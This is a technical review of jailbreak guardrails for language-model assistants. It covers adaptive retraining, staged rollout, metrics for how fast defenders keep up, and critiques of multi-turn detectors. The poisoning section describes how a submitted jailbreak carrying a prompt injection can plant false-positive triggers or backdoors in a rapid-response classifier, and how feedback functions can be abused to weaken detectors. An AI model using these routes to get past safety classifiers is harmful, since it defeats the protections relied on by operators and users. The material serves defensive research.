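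The updates didn't noticeably damage the model's other skills. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, but fell to 80% when the researchers retrained all the model's parameters instead of a small set of added ones. They also updated one model on all ten attacks in turn, and it blocked every test attack. However, they tested each attack straight after the model trained on it, so these scores don't show whether the model still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth.

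The AdaptiveGuard tests used only real attacks for updates, but in use, harmless messages would trigger updates too. The published precision implies that AdaptiveGuard flags about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as unusual. In a million messages containing 1,000 attacks, it would flag about 35,000 harmless messages and about 955 attacks. If it treated them all as hostile, most of its updates would teach it to block harmless messages.

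The tests could easily miss this kind of damage. One of the ten attacks translates harmful requests into Zulu, but the tests included no harmless messages in Zulu, so they could not detect a model that stopped the attack by blocking everything in Zulu. Ming and colleagues' method avoids this mistake by generating harmless examples disguised in the same way as the harmful ones.

AdaptiveGuard needs a median of two updates for a new attack, which take about 1.2 seconds of training in total. Sangfor's SESG is slower, but a round still takes only 16 to 24 hours. At these speeds, an operator is likely to take longer to notice an attack than to repair the guardrail. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 50 times a day, and the operator takes ten days to notice it and two days to release a fix. People will have used it 600 times by then. Halving the repair time would reduce this to 550, while halving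 the time to notice would reduce it to 350.

### Releasing an update safely

A rushed update can do more harm than the attack, because it affects every user at once. An operator could release one in seven steps:

1. Reproduce the attack on the current assistant and check that the reply is harmful. If the assistant refuses anyway, an update may not be worth the false alarms.
2. Collect harmless messages that resemble the attack, and add them to both the training data and the tests. For a role-play jailbreak, these could be requests for a bedtime story or a practice job interview.
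3. Test the new version on every earlier threat, and compare each result with the best score so far.
4. Run the new version silently on live traffic, without blocking anything.
5. Release it to a small share of users, then to more if complaints and block rates stay normal.
6. Keep the old version ready, together with its thresholds and settings, so that the operator can restore it in minutes.
7. Remove rules that no longer catch anything useful.

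The length of the silent run depends on traffic. If an update flags none of *n* harmless messages, the operator can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a new rule wrongly flags fewer than one message in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. An assistant with a million messages a day would collect these in under an hour, but one with 2,000 a day would need about two weeks. Usage also differs at night and at weekends, so even a busy operator should continue the silent run for several days.

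During a staged release, each user should stay on one version of the guardrail. If each message went to a random version, an attacker could resend a blocked message until it reached the old one. Users would also be confused if the guardrail blocked a question and then allowed it a minute later.

Rolling back an update restores the weakness it was meant to fix. For a dangerous attack, the operator could immediately add a narrow rule with an expiry date, then take the lasting fix through all seven steps. If the operator had to remove that fix, the narrow rule would still be in force.

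Old rules need review because each one can still cause false alarms. A rule that hasn't caught an attack for six months may be out of date, or attackers may be avoiding the attack it detects because the rule works. The operator can find out by rerunning the stored attacks with the rule switched off. If other detectors or the assistant stop them, the operator can remove the rule. The attacks should stay in the test set so that a later version of the guardrail doesn't let them through.

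### Poisoned updates

A guardrail that learns from attacks gives attackers some control over what it learns. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rapid Poison* for the *Rapid Response* method, which they say Anthropic uses in production as part of its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of stricter protections against misuse. An attacker submits a jailbreak that also contains a prompt injection. The injection makes the language model that writes variants of the jailbreak put a feature of the attacker's choice into the training data.

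The attacker can use this in two ways. One is to make the classifier flag harmless messages that have a particular feature, such as a subject or formatting style. A competitor or vandal could do this to make an assistant useless for some of its customers. The other is to create a backdoor, so that the classifier passes jailbreaks that contain a secret trigger, even kinds of jailbreak it was specifically trained to detect.

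In the experiments, poisoning 1% of the data produced false positive rates of up to 100% and made the classifier miss up to 96% of attacks. These are the worst cases, but 1% is a small share. If a system writes 1,000 variants of every reported jailbreak, one poisoned report in a hundred could affect 1% of the variants. The attacker doesn't need access to the harmless training data or the labels.

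The other methods also have weaknesses, though the studies behind them didn't test for poisoning. Self-training treats the detector's mistakes as correct labels, so an attacker who gets many attacks past the detector also influences its next version. GuardrailAgent picks public datasets partly by their downloads and likes, which people can inflate. The vault in prompt-shield has a feedback function that adjusts a detector's thresholds when someone reports a false alarm. If an application let any user send these reports, attackers could use them to weaken the detector.

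Human review helps, but a reviewer who confirms that a reported jailbreak is real may still overlook an injection hidden in it. The operator also has to check the language model's output. One warning sign is a feature that appears in many of the new attack examples but is unrelated to how the attack works. Limiting how many examples can come from one account or one report would make poisoning harder, although attackers can open more accounts.

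The release steps would catch some poisoned updates. If a new version flags far more messages about one subject, this should show up in the silent run, provided enough users write about that subject. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the classifier behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. Testing against old attacks won't reveal it unless one of them contains the trigger. Keeping a second detector that doesn't learn from the same reports gives some protection, since a single poisoned report can't change both.

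### How to tell whether defenders keep up

None of the studies so far follows attackers and defenders through several rounds in which each responds to the other. Piet and colleagues measured how a detector's performance declines when attackers ignore it, and *Rapid Response* measured the effect of one round of updates. *AdaptiveGuard* counts training steps.

Two lengths of time would say more. Let D be the number of days from the first successful use of an attack to the release of a fix, and A the number of days from the fix until somebody finds another attack that works. If there is only one working attack at a time, the guardrail is open to attack for a share of the time equal to

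D / (D + A).

If operators take 12 days to fix a guardrail and attackers then take 3 days to get round the fix, the guardrail is open to attack for 12 of every 15 days, or 80% of the time. Cutting the repair time to 1 day would reduce this to 25%. If repairs still took 12 days, each fix would have to hold for 36 days to get the same result. Defenders would be doing better if this share fell over many rounds, and worse if the attackers' time shrank proportionally faster than the repair time.

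Operators could measure part of D by logging when they noticed each attack and when the fix reached all users. The date of the first successful use is harder to find, because nobody notices it at the time. Operators could search old conversations for the attack once they know what to look for. They could also have testers use new attacks without warning the security team, and record how long the team takes to notice.

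To estimate A, a company could pay outside attackers to work on each new version and publish how many hours they needed to beat it. The rules, questions and rewards would have to stay the same across versions. Anthropic's bug bounties come closest, but their rules and questions changed between tests. The attackers should also have several rounds against the same team, because someone who has already beaten three versions will know a good deal about how the fourth was made.

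Every version would also need a false positive rate from a fresh sample of ordinary traffic, since a guardrail can always appear to keep up by blocking more traffic. A fixed benchmark can't replace these measurements. Ming and colleagues point out that most guardrail benchmarks don't grow as new jailbreaks appear, so a guardrail can score well on them and still miss newer attacks.

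## What tests of detectors with memory have found

Developers of detectors with memory claim that their detectors catch attacks that per-message checks miss, with acceptable levels of false alarms and delay. But most of the tests so far use attacks that fit into a single message, and Sangfor trains SESG only on single requests and exchanges.

A detector with memory may do better because it has access to the earlier turns, or because it stores something about them. Many comparisons don't separate these two explanations. Wang and colleagues, for example, classify a guardrail as "session-level" if it considers the whole conversation history, whether or not it stores anything between turns.

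Within one conversation, a detector could find everything in a stored state by rereading the transcript, so a fair test compares a detector with memory to a good detector that reads the whole transcript.

### What four detectors store

DeepContext comes from Highflame, the company where Albrethsen and colleagues work. A small language model turns each message into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network combines this list with its stored state h:

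hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × h̃ₜ.

Here h̃ₜ is a candidate for the new state, and zₜ controls how much of the old state it replaces. When zₜ is 0.1, the network keeps 90% of the old value. The final classifier uses both the state and the new message, so it can flag a blatant attack even after an innocent conversation.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, take their signal from inside the assistant's model. At each turn, their system compresses the model's internal numbers into 69 values and calculates a risk score rₜ from them. It then adds up the scores using a version of CUSUM:

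Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ln[rₜ / (1 − rₜ)] − κ),

where κ is the average of the logarithm in harmless conversations. If harmless turns typically score 0.1, κ is about −2.2. A turn that scores 0.3 then adds about 1.35, and four of them bring the total to 5.4.

When the total is fairly high but still below the alarm level, SafeDream uses a second network to simulate the next three turns 16 times, eight times with messages sampled from attacks and eight times with messages sampled from harmless conversations. If the attack simulations end with much higher totals than the harmless ones, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

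Mishra and colleagues track how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much the assistant has revealed about each person or organisation, and whether the assistant is refusing less often. Their simplest detector takes a weighted sum of these signals. CRA-Net, a recurrent network with about 52,000 parameters, learns to combine them with other features, such as the length of each reply. A variant, CRA-Net DA, is also penalised during training if the type of attack can be identified from its internal state, to encourage it to learn signs that different attacks share.

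SpecGuard, by Li and colleagues, records up to 15 yes-or-no facts about each exchange, such as whether the user has set out a harmful goal or the assistant has given procedural detail. Ten rules define the forbidden patterns. Four concern a single exchange and six concern two neighbouring ones. A rule of the second kind can take the form

F(p ∧ X q),

which means that at some turn p is true, and at the next turn q is true. Every rule requires substantive help from the assistant, so a hostile request alone never raises the alarm. Some of the facts summarise earlier turns, such as whether an old goal is still active, so a rule about neighbouring turns can depend on something the user said much earlier.

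Li and colleagues report that SpecGuard detected attacks better than open-source guard models given the same inputs, while keeping false positives under control. The table gives the developers' own results for the other three systems. The rates are per conversation, and the false positive rate for DeepContext is an estimate from its published recall and precision.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Average time of the alarm | Added delay per turn |
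|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | about 3.5% | turn 4.24 | 19 ms |
| SafeDream, three benchmarks | 89% to 92% | 6.6% to 8.0% | 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply | under 5 ms, plus up to 100 ms for a simulation |
| CRA-Net DA, reworded benchmark | 90% (set by the threshold) | 17.5% | – | about 73 ms at turn 8 |

These false positive rates are high for a product that blocks conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, DeepContext would catch 83 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 conversations and interrupt about 3,500 harmless conversations. SafeDream would catch about 90 attacks and interrupt between 6,600 and 8,000 harmless conversations.

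### Long attacks and short harmless chats

The 210 attacks in the DeepContext test had a median length of 7 turns, and the longest had 49. The 800 harmless conversations had a median of 4 turns and a maximum of 18. This difference can make a detector look better than it is, because a longer conversation gives it more chances to raise an alarm. A detector that flagged each turn at random with 20% probability would catch 79% of seven-turn attacks but flag only 59% of four-turn harmless conversations.

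The short chats also leave the false positive rate for long conversations unmeasured, and that is the most important one. At least half of the chats had ended by turn 4, which is about when DeepContext raised its alarm, on average, in the attacks it caught. If a 3.5% false positive rate applied to four-turn conversations, and every further block of four turns carried the same independent risk, DeepContext would interrupt 1 − 0.965⁵ = 16% of harmless conversations with 20 turns, and 30% of those with 40. The real figures could be lower, because turns in one conversation resemble each other, or higher if suspicion builds up in the stored state, as it did for the nurse in the running-score example.

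Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case of the length problem in CoSafe, a public collection of conversations. In their version, every gradual attack had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one, so counting turns was enough to separate the two groups perfectly.

They measured this separation with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On CoSafe, their weighted sum scored 0.9999. When they compared the same attacks with 132 real harmless chats, also three turns long, the score fell to 0.083. The harmless chats nearly always scored higher than the attacks because one of the signals responds to any change of subject.

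To avoid this, they wrote a benchmark, CRA-Bench, in which every conversation has eight user turns and each attack is paired with a harmless conversation on a similar topic. The weighted sum scored only 0.598 on this benchmark. When its threshold was set to catch 90% of attacks, it also flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations.

Some of the twins also show that remembering names can mislead a detector. In one group of attacks, the user collects facts about an invented person, while in the harmless versions the user asks about historical figures such as Marie Curie. The software recognised more names in the harmless conversations, so it treated those conversations as the more serious leaks. The weighted sum scored 0.159 on this group, which means that it usually ranked harmless conversations above attacks.

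### Seeing the history or storing a state

The DeepContext test gives the best evidence for a stored state, because some of its opponents could read the history too. Albrethsen and colleagues ran four language models as judges, once with the full conversation and once with only the last five turns:

| Judge | F1 with the full conversation | F1 with the last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
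| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

DeepContext scored 0.84. None of the judges did better with the full conversation than with five turns, which fits the explanation that a long, harmless opening distracts them. The comparison with Granite Guardian is especially useful because the two had similar false positive rates, about 3.1% and 3.5%, but Granite Guardian caught 57% of the attacks while DeepContext caught 83%.

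However, memory may not explain the whole difference. Highflame trained DeepContext on about 437,000 conversations, including other samples from three of the datasets in the test, while the judges were ready-made models. DeepContext also led on JailbreakBench, a set of single prompts, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for the best of the others. That test has no earlier turns to remember, so the lead must come from DeepContext's training or the way it reads a message. The same strengths could account for much of its lead on conversations. Albrethsen and colleagues did not test DeepContext with its memory switched off, which would have shown how much of that lead depends on memory.

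Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream with parts removed, but their comparison with other guardrails is weak evidence about the effect of memory. The five external guardrails classified each turn separately, so SafeDream had the advantage of access to the conversation history as well as a stored state. On the largest benchmark, the external guardrails caught 52% to 73% of attacks and flagged 15% to 22% of harmless conversations.

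The more informative version is SafeDream without the network that predicts how the state changes:

| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeDream | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without the prediction network | 83.0% | 9.8% | 0.30 |
| Without the running total | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |

Even without its prediction network, SafeDream uses internal numbers that can reflect earlier turns, because the assistant's model reads the whole conversation before SafeDream takes them. Yan and colleagues describe this version as single-turn classification, but it already did much better than the one-turn guardrails. Adding the network raised recall by about 6 points, lowered the false positive rate by about 2 points and gave warning 0.8 turns earlier.

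Even these differences are uncertain. The published F1 scores don't fit the recall and false positive rates if all versions faced the same mix of attacks and harmless conversations. In a separate experiment, a network that processed each turn independently had an AUROC of only 0.517. That is hard to reconcile with a supposedly single-turn version that catches 83% of attacks at a 9.8% false positive rate.

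Without the running total, SafeDream caught more attacks and caught them earlier, but it also flagged many more harmless conversations. In this system, adding up the scores mainly prevents false alarms, because one suspicious turn is not enough to flag a conversation.

The strongest evidence against needing a stored state comes from tests by Mishra and colleagues. Given the full transcripts from CRA-Bench, the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini separated attacks from harmless conversations perfectly. The researchers' own detector, CRA-Net DA, which stores a state, scored 0.919. On a larger version of the benchmark with five kinds of attack, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 and a small Qwen3Guard model scored 0.992, although neither had trained on the benchmark.

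Perfect scores also suggest that these attacks are easy to recognise from the whole conversation. In the DeepContext test, a larger Qwen3Guard model caught only 36% of attacks even with the earlier turns available. AUROC measures ranking, so a model can score well on it and still miss many attacks at its default threshold, but differences between the two tests' conversations probably also contribute to the gap. An operator cannot use either test to predict how well a transcript reader will work on other traffic.

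SpecGuard can check a live conversation turn by turn, keeping its place in each rule, or work this out afterwards from a saved transcript. Li and colleagues report that the two methods agree on the same dialogue. Keeping a state between turns therefore saves work but doesn't let SpecGuard detect anything extra. Any advantage over guard models that read the same text must come from SpecGuard's facts and rules.

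### How early the alarm comes

DeepContext raised its alarm at turn 4.24 on average, compared with 5.03 for Granite Guardian and 5.83 for Prompt Guard 2. Qwen3Guard was earlier, at 3.12, but missed most of the attacks. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest it found mainly the obvious ones. Because the average includes only detected attacks, a detector can get a better score by missing the slow ones. The turn number alone also doesn't show whether the assistant had already given a harmful answer.

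SafeDream's measure takes account of the answer:

lead = turn of the first harmful reply − turn of the alarm.

A lead of 2 means two turns of warning. A lead of 0 is still in time, because SafeDream checks the conversation before the assistant replies. The average lead of 1.11 turns on the largest benchmark is therefore more than a guardrail needs, if few individual alarms come late. The average doesn't show how many do, because one alarm with a lead of 3 would offset three alarms that each came one turn too late.

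Whether SafeDream warns in time also depends on what counts as a harmful reply. Yan and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if at least two of three classifiers labelled it so, and SafeDream raised the alarm an average of 1.11 turns before the first such reply. When one classifier was enough, the alarm came an average of 1.53 turns after the first harmful reply. When all three had to agree, it came 1.54 turns before. SafeDream did better than the other methods they compared at each setting.

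This measure disadvantages guardrails that check replies. WildGuard, one of the five in the comparison, had an average lead of −0.53, but it was judging the assistant's replies, so it could rarely raise a correct alarm before a harmful reply existed. If the operator holds back each reply until WildGuard has checked it, an alarm on the first harmful reply is early enough to protect the user. SpecGuard holds replies back in the same way.

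An early alarm also has to rely on weaker evidence. In a conversation from a public hacking contest, the user asks the assistant who it thinks they are, and DeepContext blocks the question with a risk score of 0.541. Many people ask that question without planning anything, and the block looks perceptive only in hindsight, because the user claims to be an administrator in the next message. SafeDream also had more false alarms when it had less to compare against. Its false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 25.6% when its simulations included only attack messages and no harmless ones.

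### Conversations that software wrote

Half of the 210 attacks in the DeepContext test came from three collections made by automated attackers, and the other half came from two collections made by human testers and one of mixed origin. The SafeDream and CRA-Bench tests depend much more on generated text, which can contain patterns that real conversations lack.

For each attack, Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns. This prevents the detector from relying on subject or length. But GPT-4o didn't write the attacks, so the detector may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

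They also replaced any harmless conversation in which one of their three classifiers flagged a turn. This helps prevent harmful conversations from being labeled harmless, but it also removes the harmless conversations most likely to cause false alarms. A nurse's questions about dangerous doses, for example, might have been excluded. The reported false positive rate of 6.6% to 8.0% may therefore underestimate the rate for an assistant that regularly discusses sensitive subjects.

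CRA-Bench shows how much a detector can depend on wording. Mishra and colleagues built the original conversations from a small set of templates, then had a language model reword the templates and repeated the test:

| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, reworded | Harmless conversations flagged, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 42.5% |
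| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

On the original wording, CRA-Net flagged only 0.8% of harmless conversations. It had evidently learned many of the templates rather than the pattern of an attack. The extra training penalty in CRA-Net DA prevented most of this loss.

The penalty didn't help with unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers trained CRA-Net DA on two kinds of attack and tested it on a third, its AUROC was 0.167 for requests that a user had split into pieces and 0.133 for users collecting facts about a person. When they trained it on four kinds, its average AUROC on the kind left out rose to 0.647. Memory alone evidently isn't enough for a detector to learn what harmful conversations have in common, and a new kind of multi-turn attack would probably still require new training examples.

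Results on conversations from outside the benchmark were mixed. Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net only on CRA-Bench, then tested it on 750 attacks that they describe as human-written and 222 real harmless chats, all with three user turns. CRA-Net ranked the conversations well, scoring 0.919, compared with 0.695 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.997 for Qwen3Guard. However, with the threshold from CRA-Bench, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats.

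The published figures for Qwen3Guard on this test also contain an error. They give it a false positive rate of 100% when it catches 90% of attacks, which is impossible for a detector with an AUROC of 0.997.

CRA-Net DA's threshold is even harder to trust. The detector flagged all of 1,000 real chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. Mishra and colleagues recommend the higher threshold, which they chose using those same chats. The gap is so narrow that a small change in the traffic could move many chats across it. Mishra and colleagues also report that the detector catches 100% of the benchmark attacks at the higher threshold and 90% at the lower one. Raising a threshold can't make a detector catch more, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

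### Whether memory saves time

DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds per turn on a graphics processor, or 474 on an ordinary processor. In the same test, Llama Guard 4 took 43 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard took 64. Granite Guardian took 125 milliseconds according to the results table, but 1,430 according to the discussion. All of these delays except the 1,430 milliseconds are short enough for a chat, so DeepContext's speed matters more for the operator's computing bill than for the user.

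Like Anthropic's probe, SafeDream works only if the operator can read the numbers inside the assistant's model. Its delay is under 5 milliseconds when that model is already running. Yan and colleagues tested it on one model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. To use it with a different model, an operator would have to repeat part of the setup and retrain the prediction network.

The software by Mishra and colleagues gains little speed from its memory. CRA-Net runs in a fraction of a millisecond, but calculating the signals takes 73 milliseconds at turn 8, 407 at turn 32 and 1,743 at turn 128, because the software reprocesses the whole conversation each turn. Llama Guard 3 processed a complete eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. Updating the signals instead of recalculating them could be much faster.

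### A test that would settle the matter

Researchers could find out what memory adds by training one detector in several versions, with the same language model and the same examples:

| Version | What it reads at each turn | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| A | The latest message | Nothing |
| B | The last five turns | Nothing |
| C | The full transcript | Nothing |
| D | The latest message | A state that it updates |

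Comparing A with C would measure the value of seeing the history, and comparing C with D would measure what the detector gains or loses by storing a state instead of rereading it. B would show whether a short window is enough. The researchers should also test the best ready-made guard model on the full transcript, in case all four versions are weak.

The harmless conversations should be real and as long as the attacks, and many should come from nurses, security engineers and other people with good reasons to discuss dangerous subjects. Researchers should have people label them, keep the ones that existing classifiers flag, and report false positives separately for conversations of 5, 20 and 50 turns.

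The attackers should talk to the guarded assistant live, because a real attacker can rephrase after a refusal or take a slower route, while the messages in a recorded attack stay the same whatever the guardrail does. Live attacks differ from one version to the next, so the test needs a large sample. The researchers would need about 900 attacks against each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in recall from 80% to 85%, and the DeepContext test had 210 attacks in total.

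Each version would need a threshold chosen in advance on separate traffic. If a version raised no false alarms in about 3,000 harmless conversations, that would give 95% confidence that it met a target of interrupting at most one in 1,000. The main result should be the share of attacks in which the user received a harmful answer, with people checking a sample of the answers, because the lead in the SafeDream test reversed depending on the choice of classifiers.

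If C and D stopped the same share of attacks, the operator could choose between them based on compute use, privacy and how easily an engineer can explain a verdict. Attacks that continue across several conversations would need a separate test, because the published tests of DeepContext, SafeDream and CRA-Net all score one conversation at a time.
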